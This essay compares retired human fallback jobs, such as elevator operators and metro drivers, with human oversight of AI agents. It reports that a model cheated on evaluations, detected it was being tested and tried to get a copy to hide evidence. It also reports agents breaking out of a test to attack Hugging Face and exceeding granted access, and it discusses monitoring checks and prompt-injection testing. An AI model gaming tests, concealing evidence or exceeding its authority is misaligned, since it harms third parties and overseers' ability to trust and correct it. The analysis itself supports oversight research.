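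Under a law California passed in 2024, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can, from July 2026, issue a notice to the company, since there is no driver to ticket. Each car must have a two-way voice link that connects police and firefighters to a remote human operator, and officials can send a message telling a company's cars to leave or avoid an area.

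## What the retired posts had in common

California now requires every driverless car to have a voice link to a human operator, much as the American safety code does for elevators, even though elevators have lost their onboard operators and taxis are losing their drivers. The earlier cases share other features too, and seven of those features look like conditions for retiring a post.

- A closed and fully specified task. Designers can list in advance what the system has to do and the situations it will meet.
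- A safe state that the system can reach without a person.
- Failures that people notice, that stay in one place and that somebody can undo.
- Reliability shown by outside evidence. The count of failures comes from passengers, police, rival firms or inspectors, and does not depend on what the system reports about itself.
- Functions that other people can take over, such as a call-taker, a mechanic or an engineer.
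- An owner who stays answerable for harm after the operator has gone.
- Users who accept the change.

| Post | Closed task | Safe state | Visible, local, reversible failures | Outside evidence | Functions moved | Answerable owner | Users accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Yes | Mostly | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevator operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
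| Metro drivers | Nearly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Trading floors that closed | Matching only | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York trading floor | Matching only | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Divided |
| New York subway attendants | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Drivers of road vehicles | No | Partly | Partly | Injuries only | Partly | Partly | Divided |

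These grades are judgements, and it is easier to grade a case generously once the post is gone. In 1954, when owners still paid operators to ride in automatic cars, the entry for elevator users would have been "no".

The subway attendants still have their jobs even though they do well on the technical conditions, and the closed trading floors do worse on the first condition than elevators. So the technical conditions don't cleanly separate the retired posts from the surviving ones. The columns for functions and users separate them better, although hindsight affects those columns the most.

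### The task and the way it fails

Running an elevator comes closest to a closed task, and driving on a city street is at the other extreme. An elevator has one shaft, a fixed list of floors and a door at each, so an engineer can write down every move it may make.

Engineers often limited what a machine had to handle by changing its surroundings. AT&T put letters on the telephone dial, and metro operators built platform doors. Waymo drives only on streets it has mapped, which is a weaker version of this approach because it cannot keep cyclists and roadworks off them.

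Trading floors fit this condition least well. An order book matches buyers with sellers, but no program took over the New York specialists' duty to trade when nobody else would. Regulators introduced price bands across all exchanges only after the crash of May 2010. Yokohama's metro had a smaller gap of the same kind, because its designers never gave a machine the driver's job of noticing which way the train was moving. Owners can evidently retire a post before anyone has fully specified its task, and may learn through an accident what they left out.

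The case for a safe state is strongest for elevators, where it mattered well before anyone thought of removing the operator. According to *The Evolution of Elevators*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, fraying ropes and other mechanical failures caused so many dangerous accidents that factory owners were reluctant to use early elevators even for cargo. Airliners also support the condition, since they cannot simply stop in flight and still carry pilots. The condition is hardest to apply on the road, where a Cruise taxi dragged a woman while pulling over to what its engineers had considered a safe place.

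In nearly every elevator, failures were visible, local and reversible, because a stuck car strands a few people who can ring for help. The telephone network also met this condition when operators began to leave, but it later stopped meeting it. A faulty exchange in the 1920s cut off one town or district. In 1990 one flaw spread through AT&T's switches nationwide in an afternoon, and there was no manual service to return to. The condition can hold when an owner abolishes a post and lapse later as engineers connect more machines, without anyone having to reconsider the decision.

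### Why reliability did not settle the matter

Outside evidence was fairly easy to get for telephones. A caller who reached the wrong number knew it at once, whatever the exchange had recorded. AT&T could also test the equipment itself instead of trusting a supplier's claims. Feigenbaum and Gross describe how its engineers extensively tested and observed exchanges in 1904 that independent companies were already running on Strowger's system in Massachusetts, Illinois, Ohio and Michigan. The Yokohama train had no such outside check when it wrongly reported that it had changed direction.

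By 1917 AT&T's own equipment matched human operators on speed and errors, and the company's engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent, but the last exchange did not convert until 1978. Good equipment was necessary, but the timing of conversion depended on money and on the reorganisation that automatic switching required.

The elevator is only partly an example of a job that outlasted the need for it. Self-service cars existed for decades before operators left, but Gray explains that the first ones suited only small buildings, so most of the delay before 1950 came from a lack of capability. Only the last few years of the delay, when owners put operators in cars that did not need them, show that a capable and reliable machine was not enough to end the job.

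Most of the elevators at the New York subway stations with elevator attendants have run without anyone at the controls since 2004. The attendants' supporters don't need to show that the elevators are unreliable, because they want the attendants there for another reason. In NY1's *Subway station elevator attendants in Upper Manhattan may get reassigned* (2018), one rider said that having them there made people feel safer when they came home late at night.

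Other posts were retired before anyone had shown that the automation was reliable, so reliability was not decisive there either. Traders left London's futures floor for Frankfurt's screens because trading on them was cheaper and other traders were moving. Once the floor handled almost none of the business, it was not worth keeping, even if its people would have coped better in a crisis. Waymo removed its drivers before its cars had driven far enough to estimate how often they kill people. It could do so because it bore the early risk, had good evidence on less serious crashes, and did not need regulators to approve its driving software in advance.

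Reliability still matters. A company that removed the operators from elevators that often dropped would soon lose its passengers. But in the break-even test, reliability appears only in f, the number of failures. The result also depends on the wage, the loss per failure and the share of failures a person would catch, and competition or a court can force a different decision.

### Where the work went

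All four retired posts support the fifth condition. Call centres answer trapped elevator passengers, and control rooms watch metro trains. Mechanics maintained the new telephone switches, and remote engineers restored the network in 1990. Rule-makers took over part of the specialists' work by deciding at what price trading should stop. Unlike the others, they exercise their judgement months or years before the emergency.

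Some of the work went to users. Callers dial their own numbers and look them up, and elevator passengers press their own buttons. A few users refused it. Feigenbaum and Gross mention telephone customers who were upset at having to dial, and suggest that some hired secretaries to place and take their calls, which would have moved an operator's job from the telephone company's payroll to the customer's.

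No person or machine took over some of the other functions. In 1981 a columnist for The Christian Science Monitor mourned the loss of Maydell and Lydia, elevator operators whose building was converting to automatic elevators. The writer thought the two women had made the tenants a kind of family. The elevator company promised better service, and it may well have been right about getting people upstairs. But nobody had hired the women to introduce neighbours to one another, so no owner would have listed this among the functions to reassign.

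New York's subway station agents, who sit in booths built for selling tokens, show how a side function can become the reason for a post. In January 2026 the MTA decided to stop paying overtime for replacements when agents were ill or on holiday, and to leave their booths locked for the eight-hour shift instead. Nicholas Moyne, a judge in Manhattan, blocked the policy on 18 September (Nessen, 2026, *MTA loses bid to eliminate mandatory staffing of subway token booths*). Agents give directions to riders with mobility impairments and visual disabilities and help them use fare machines. Moyne held that locked booths would deprive these riders of equal access, and that the MTA should have held a public hearing first.

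His ruling accepted a discrimination argument much like the one Justice Sweeting had left for later hearings in the attendants' case. It makes the attendants' posts look safer, although another court could disagree. It also makes the last condition harder to meet. Average satisfaction is the wrong measure of acceptance if most riders are content with a machine but a minority cannot use the station without help.

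#### Who answers, and who had a choice

In every case where the post was retired, an owner could be held responsible, though the process was sometimes slow. The lawsuit over the subway's broken elevators began in 2017 and was settled nine years later, in 2026. According to Khalifeh, the dispute had by then narrowed to how the MTA should tell riders about long outages.

Responsibility was less clear at Yokohama, where an operator and two manufacturers had not settled who should check that the parts worked together. Dividing the work among companies makes a post easier to abolish, but it can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. With Aurora's truck, by contrast, PACCAR expected to share the blame for an accident and asked for an observer, so a person stayed in the cab.

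People who accepted automation did not all have the same choice. Futures traders chose the screen when they could still have traded on the floor. Most telephone subscribers had one local company, which often raised its rates when it introduced dialling, so their acceptance shows little more than that they wanted a telephone. Elevator passengers in tall buildings had only the stairs as an alternative. A radio report carried by WLRN (2015) said that Google's driverless-car designers were studying how elevator makers had won passengers over, and hoped to avoid a similar fifty-year wait. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had paying passengers in cars with no driver within a few years, so fear seems to have been a smaller obstacle for taxi customers than the elevator history suggested. Other road users and city officials did not choose the taxis, and some officials still object to them.

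### Whether "fully retired" is the right description

The posts of elevator operator and GoA4 metro driver are retired under the definition used so far, because nobody stands by on the spot. But the human role as a whole is not fully retired in either case, because a passenger who presses the alarm button still expects a person to answer.

One useful measure may be how long a system could run if all its remote staff stayed at home. Most elevators would probably carry passengers for weeks, though anyone trapped in one would be in more trouble than before. An electronic exchange could match orders until the first serious fault or disputed trade. Judging by San Francisco's power cut, a driverless taxi fleet would run into difficulty much sooner. By this measure, automation has replaced the elevator operator much more completely than the taxi driver, even though both vehicles may run with no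 staff on board.

The number of machines per remote worker also matters, because a company with one person watching each taxi has only moved the post. "Retired at the machine" is accurate for the elevator, the metro and the closed trading floors, but a reader judging safety still needs to know who is working remotely.

### How often posts disappear

This comparison includes the first four cases because their posts disappeared, so they help explain how posts disappear but provide almost no basis for estimating how often this happens.

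Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 300 kinds of fallback post, that 60 of them meet all seven conditions, and that owners have retired ten of those 60 and none of the others. Someone who studied only the ten retired kinds would find that they all met the conditions, and might predict that any post meeting them will be retired. But owners have retired only one in six of the kinds that meet the conditions, and a study of retired posts leaves out the other 50.

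Including posts that survived reduces the problem a little. The Docklands line, for example, has kept attendants on trains that can drive themselves, for ordinary reasons such as the lack of platform doors. But the cases are still few, and the seven conditions came from the same cases the table tests them on. With as many conditions as rows, some pattern was almost certain to appear. A fair test would list every automatic system that had a human fallback in some year, grade each one without knowing what happened to it later, and then check which ones lost the human fallback.

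Employment statistics provide the nearest thing to a count of occupations eliminated by automation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist Bessen (2016) traced the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010. He found only one, elevator operator, whose decline and disappearance could be largely attributed to automation. Many press accounts, including the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*, give the number of occupations in the census as 270.

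Other occupations vanished for different reasons. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* repeats a breakdown in which 32 occupations, such as boardinghouse keeper, disappeared for lack of demand, and five, such as telegraph operator, became obsolete. By that count, automation accounts for one of the 38 disappearances. Another 233 occupations remained, so automation eliminated fewer than one in 250 overall.

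#### What Bessen counted

Bessen distinguishes complete automation, in which machines take over a whole occupation, from partial automation, in which they take over some of its tasks or reduce the time those tasks take. Complete automation must reduce employment in the occupation, but partial automation may increase it because cheaper work can attract more customers.

His examples are weavers and bank tellers. During the 19th century machines took over more than 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but people bought so much more cloth that the number of weavers rose. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year from 2000 to the time of his study.

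The number of telephone operators kept rising for decades after the first dial exchanges opened, then collapsed. Bessen treats them as an occupation that shrank while others, such as receptionists, grew, so he does not count them as eliminated, even though the switchboard post they once held has vanished from every American exchange. He counts only elevator operators as eliminated, though a few dozen buildings in New York still had them in 2017.

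This limits what the finding can say about fallbacks.

- An occupation is much broader than a post. A metro line can lose all its drivers, or an exchange its floor, while the occupation continues elsewhere and the national count does not change.
- Most of the 271 occupations were never fallbacks. Barbers and carpenters did not stand by machines in case they failed, so one in 271 is not the chance that a fallback will be retired.
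- The cause is a matter of judgement. Census officials merge occupations that have become too small, and each census has used its own classification, so Bessen had to examine every category that had been renamed or absorbed. He also excludes work that moves to customers, such as printing an airline ticket at a kiosk. By that rule some of the elevator operator's job was not automated either, because passengers took over pressing the buttons.
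- The record covers one country and ends in 2010. Bessen wrote that new AI might be able to automate jobs completely, although he thought it unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near future.

The finding is still evidence against treating the elevator operator as the normal case. Bessen reports that in 2013 Frey and Osborne, working with a group of machine learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the day, among them accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later none of the 37 had been completely automated. Three years is a short time, given how long AT&T took, but people who know a technology well may still overlook tasks in somebody else's job. In Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, Bessen said that the usual picture of automation, in which whole jobs disappear, tends to be very unrealistic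 about "how complex humans and human jobs are".

### Whether an owner can bring the person back

Yokohama's metro put drivers back on its trains within three days, after 25 years without them. The trains still had driving desks, and staff on a driverless line probably still have to move a failed train by hand now and then. New York's trading floor reopened after two months, and London's metal-trading Ring after eighteen. Their members kept working in the same markets from elsewhere, so they lost little skill.

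Tokyo's exchange had no such option in 2020, and neither did AT&T in 1990. A fallback that takes months to rebuild is no use in a failure that ends the same day, though it may be worth having when engineers need months to find and fix the cause.

Feigenbaum and Gross use their model of interdependent tasks to explain why AT&T was slow to automate, but it also explains why going back is expensive. In the invented example given earlier, the unit cost was 0.85 with everything manual and 0.65 with both switching and billing automated. Returning to manual switching while keeping automatic billing would raise the cost to 0.90, which is worse than the old manual system because the rest of the business is no longer set up for operators. To get back even to 0.85, AT&T would have had to reverse the billing too, along with the numbering, directories and telephone sets.

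An owner can compare the cost of keeping the option with its value. Suppose that a metro line loses $200,000 for each day it is closed, that once in 25 years a fault would close it for 90 days, and that drivers could prevent 60 percent of the loss. The ability to bring them back is then worth 90 × $200,000 × 0.6 ÷ 25, or $432,000 a year. If keeping 30 employees in practice cost $5,000 each, the line would pay $150,000 a year for it. These numbers are again invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the driving desks. The value also depends on how soon the drivers could start. If training new ones took 80 of the 90 days, the option would be worth only $48,000 a year, and the owner would save money by giving it up.

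Owners may never make this comparison, because they often lose the ability to run equipment by hand as a by-product of buying something new. An owner who replaced a dual-control elevator with a purely automatic one was buying a better elevator, and gave up the operator's lever in the process. A metro operator that orders trains without driving desks does the same.

The skill of driving is in no danger yet, because millions of people practise it every day in their own cars. A taxi company could hire drivers as long as that remains true and its vehicles have steering wheels. Cruise would have had little trouble finding drivers after its 2023 crash, but by then regulators no longer trusted the company.

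## How general-purpose AI compares with these conditions today

The abilities a system needs before its human supervisor can leave are much harder to define for general-purpose AI than for a driverless taxi. The taxi takes people from one place to another on streets that its makers have mapped, while a general-purpose AI system may repair a program for one user, draft a contract for the next and plan an experiment for a third.

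Most of the evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering. Researchers know much less about how people supervise AI in hospitals or law firms.

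### An open-ended task

An elevator needs only a floor number from its passenger, but people who give work to an AI agent usually leave out information and supply it along the way. Anthropic sampled 500,000 occasions when users interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code, and 500,000 when the agent stopped by itself. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), and in another 13 percent of cases it asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude classified the reasons, so these shares are rough.

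The user therefore defines the task as well as acting as the fallback, and nobody can verify in advance that an agent meets a specification its user is still writing. Users seem to take defining the task seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out a single action.

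Some work does have a result that a machine can check. A program passes its tests or fails them, so developers can train a model on thousands of attempts by rewarding the successful ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best, and warned that progress in other fields may not have sped up similarly.

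In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included tasks that depend on judgement and are harder to check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and may be hard to please, but producing no useful designs is still a poor result.

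### How often agents succeed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do each task, times them, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. Its 80 percent horizon is always shorter. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes on a larger set.

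A company thinking of removing a fallback would want to know the horizon at 99 percent or higher. In METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, H the 50 percent horizon and k the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.5, H is 289 minutes, and the 80 percent figure gives a k of about 0.41. Setting p to 0.99 then gives a task length of about seven seconds. This is an extrapolation far outside the range of the tasks, not a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation publishes no 99 percent horizon because estimating one would need many more tasks, all very short, and one broken task could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to be growing at a similar pace.

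The curve also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. In METR's example, an agent running GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If users could recognise the tasks it always fails beforehand, they could keep them out of the agent's operating domain. But METR normally runs each task only six times. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound for driverless cars, an agent that succeeds every time could still have a failure rate of up to 39 percent on that task.

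METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of somebody's job. The people it times are new to the task, and an experienced employee would be faster. Most of its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clearer instructions than ordinary work and results that a program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Models have nonetheless improved very fast. METR (2026) acknowledged that by January 2026 the larger task set contained few tasks the latest models could not do, and it now regards any figure above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.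 Forty hours is about eight times the figure for Opus 4.5 less than a year earlier, but the two results come from different tasks and the newer one is second-hand.

#### OpenAI's figures from its own researchers

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026) also reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI researchers gave the company's agents needed at least one human intervention.

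A second instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 18 November. It is subtitled "The jagged frontier" and includes estimates of how often agents finish a task without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Of these tasks, monitoring a training run is closest to what Bainbridge's plant operators did.

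OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, uses OpenAI's data to argue against the more dramatic forecasts. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Researchers may also have delegated messier work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But a company deciding whether to remove a reviewer has to deal with the work as it arrives, so OpenAI's figures are more useful than METR's for that decision.

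An agent that fails most of the time can still save labour. Suppose that a task takes a person six hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and that the person redoes the whole task whenever the attempt fails. At March's success rate of 13 percent, using the agent takes 1 + 0.87 × 6 = 6.2 hours on average, slightly longer than working without it. At October's 35 percent, it takes 4.9 hours. Somebody who skipped the check would spend almost no time, but would accept a wrong result about two times out of three. This helps explain how OpenAI's researchers can use agents all day and still supervise them closely. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

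### Evidence that does not depend on the system

Outsiders can count a driverless taxi's crashes because the police and the people it hits will report them. Evidence about AI agents comes mostly from tests, which an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. METR found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls such behaviour cheating and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

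The result depended on how METR treated the cheating, as METR (2026) set out.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

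METR also observed the model reasoning about the environment in which it was being evaluated. Metro engineers never had this problem, because a train can't know that it is being tested. The 3/n bound assumes that a system behaves the same way in service as in testing. If a model behaves properly in 1,000 tests, the bound puts its rate of misbehaviour at no more than 0.3 percent. But if the model recognised 900 of them as tests, and behaves differently when it recognises one, only the other 100 are good evidence, and the bound rises to 3 percent. Evaluators may not know which tests the model recognised, in which case they can't calculate the bound.

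METR thought that any worse tendencies in the model would probably have come to light, because its bad behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught incidents through monitoring and shared them. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Fewer incidents suggest that an elevator has become safer, but with such a model they could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, and METR said that telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

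METR has since had more of that access at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR they use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for researchers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

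The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed the report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it told readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight. Waymo's mileage figures also come from the company, but anyone can download its crash data and challenge its method.

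### What happens when agents fail

Most agents have a good safe state. For example, an agent that edits a separate copy of a program can stop at any moment, and its user can throw the copy away. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though it could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in one job. If each had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, 55 percent of jobs with 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain kinds of job.

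Three near misses inside Anthropic show how ordinary work can lead to a serious failure. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Another tried to shut down about two thousand groups of running processes, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. A third needed to arrange read-only access to billing records but tried to arrange full administrative control. None of the agents was following a hostile instruction. An automatic check blocked all three actions before they ran, and that was enough to prevent harm.

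#### The Hugging Face incident

No such check was in place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the outside world. The agents were authorised to attack targets inside the test, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

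Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. Hugging Face noticed the problem first, as a telephone caller would notice a wrong number, but OpenAI didn't know that it had anything to stop. The failure wasn't local either, because it began in one company's test and did its damage at another. OpenAI could shut down its own systems, but that would not undo the break-in at Hugging Face.

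This was also a common-cause failure, like that of AT&T's switches in 1990. About 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, so copies do not all behave identically, but the 700 that took part did not fail independently. A company that replaced 700 employees with agents would have to consider that they might all fail at the same time.

OpenAI had something like an emergency stop. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. In August it placed further security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of that class in the workloads it analysed fell by 59 percent, but increased use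 by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Stopping a model therefore differs from stopping a metro train, because it frees processors for other models that may also need watching.

### What people at the post do now

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action, which made the user a small-scale human fallback. According to Anthropic, users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not in itself a problem, but many users had also stopped reading them. By June, 62 percent of users had switched the checks off at some point or told the program not to ask again about a broad class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

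Anthropic then measured how many dangerous commands people catch. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. A separate AI model that automatically checks commands blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the AI model's rate stayed the same. The vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited would predict the testers' decline.

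The study can also be used to estimate how much a person adds once the automatic check is running, which matters more for the break-even test. Testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5 percent, although with only six cases the true share could be anywhere between 2 and 11 percent. The 5 percent happens to match the invented figure used earlier for an operator who had been out of practice for years. At their usual rate, testers would have caught about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people as well, so a human and an automatic check are not independent safeguards.

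The result may understate how well people do at work. The testers used a practice environment, where destroying a file had no consequences for them, and programmers may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because customers who let agents run unattended get more use out of them. By its own count, teams that adopted the automatic check proposed about 25 percent more code changes. The programmer and blogger Willison agrees that people cannot approve actions safely all day, but points out that the check still lets 11 percent of dangerous commands through.

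Willison worries more about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 such attacks ten times each against recent Claude models with the automatic check on, and none succeeded. Repeats of one attack are hardly independent, so the 3/n bound is safer to apply to the 72 scenarios than to the 720 attempts, which allows a success rate of up to about 4 percent. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model, and a real attacker would adapt to the current one.

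#### Where companies have already reduced review

On 14 August Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Claude Code now goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. People therefore still handle the unusual and dangerous cases but lose the routine ones on which they might have practised, an arrangement Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

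Other companies have moved the review instead of dropping it. Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, lets research agents run overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. Garner Health made the automatic check the default for all 550 of its employees. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. Like many telephone exchanges' switchboards, this small human fallback closed because a machine did the work and people stopped asking for a person.

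Experienced users also supervise differently. In Anthropic's study from February, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and it would put the user in a better position than a plant operator, because the work on the screen keeps changing. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder jobs, which go wrong more often.

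Watching agents takes time, though, and they are doing more and more work. In October the average OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, Infobae reports. Someone who spent eight hours a day only checking that work could give each hour of it about ten minutes. Two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once during their busiest periods. Few seem to want to go back to earlier ways of working. In an internal poll, 27 out of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

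People are less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Overall, 73 percent of the actions it sampled appeared to involve a person. Anthropic inferred this from data available in its own systems, so it may have missed later reviews by customers, and it could not tell whether the person was paying attention.

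The work of coming up with central ideas for new AI models has hardly shifted from people to AI. OpenAI's researchers attributed every central idea behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited only people. Only a few researchers were interviewed, and one had no confidence that people would keep this lead for long.

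#### Responsibility and the European rules

A user who approves a dangerous command has, on paper, authorised it. But if 86 percent of people would have approved it too, holding that user responsible makes them much like what Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge". Removing the prompt is more honest in one respect, because the decision is then attributed to the company's software, which made it. However, Anthropic does not promise to pay for harm from the 11 percent of dangerous commands that get through, and it warns that the check does not eliminate risk. The condition of an answerable owner is therefore much further from being met than it was for elevators, where the building's owner was the obvious person to sue.

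Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

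Most coding agents fall outside this category, although the same model could fall inside it if an employer used it to rank applicants. Article 14 requires more than an "approve" button, since having one doesn't ensure that people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers had one and refused only about one dangerous command in seven. But the article does not generally require a person to approve every action. A maker could perhaps comply with an automatic check, a way to stop the system and a person who reviews selected cases, if it could show that this person catches mistakes.

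## Arguments over whether the human role in general AI could lapse

A person who reviews selected cases does much less than the elevator operators who rode in every car, and the role could shrink further. One could argue that it will disappear from general-purpose AI.

1. People keep a human beside an AI system for the sake of the results.
2. Each reason for doing so weakens as the system becomes more reliable.
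3. AI can become reliable enough.
4. So the reasons will expire, as they did for elevator operators.

Even if the first three claims are true, they show only that the reasons for a human role could stop applying, not when. An owner may also abolish a post too early because the person in it has lost the skill to help, even though the machine still fails.

### Reasons that better machines would not remove

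Some people want human involvement for its own sake. A defendant may want a person to decide on a prison sentence even if software would decide more consistently. Few people care in this way whether a person checks a computer program or renews a prescription for blood pressure pills. A judge who decides a case is also doing the job, not standing by in case a machine fails. So this preference is a reason to keep people in some jobs, but rarely as a fallback.

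The claim that every reason weakens with reliability is more doubtful.

| Reason to keep a person | Effect of a more reliable system |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | Weakens, because fewer errors remain |
| Handling situations outside the design | Weakens if the system copes with new situations, which is hard to show |
| Bringing people to safety | Weakens, though each remaining failure needs the same rescue |
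| Reassuring users | Usually weakens after a delay |
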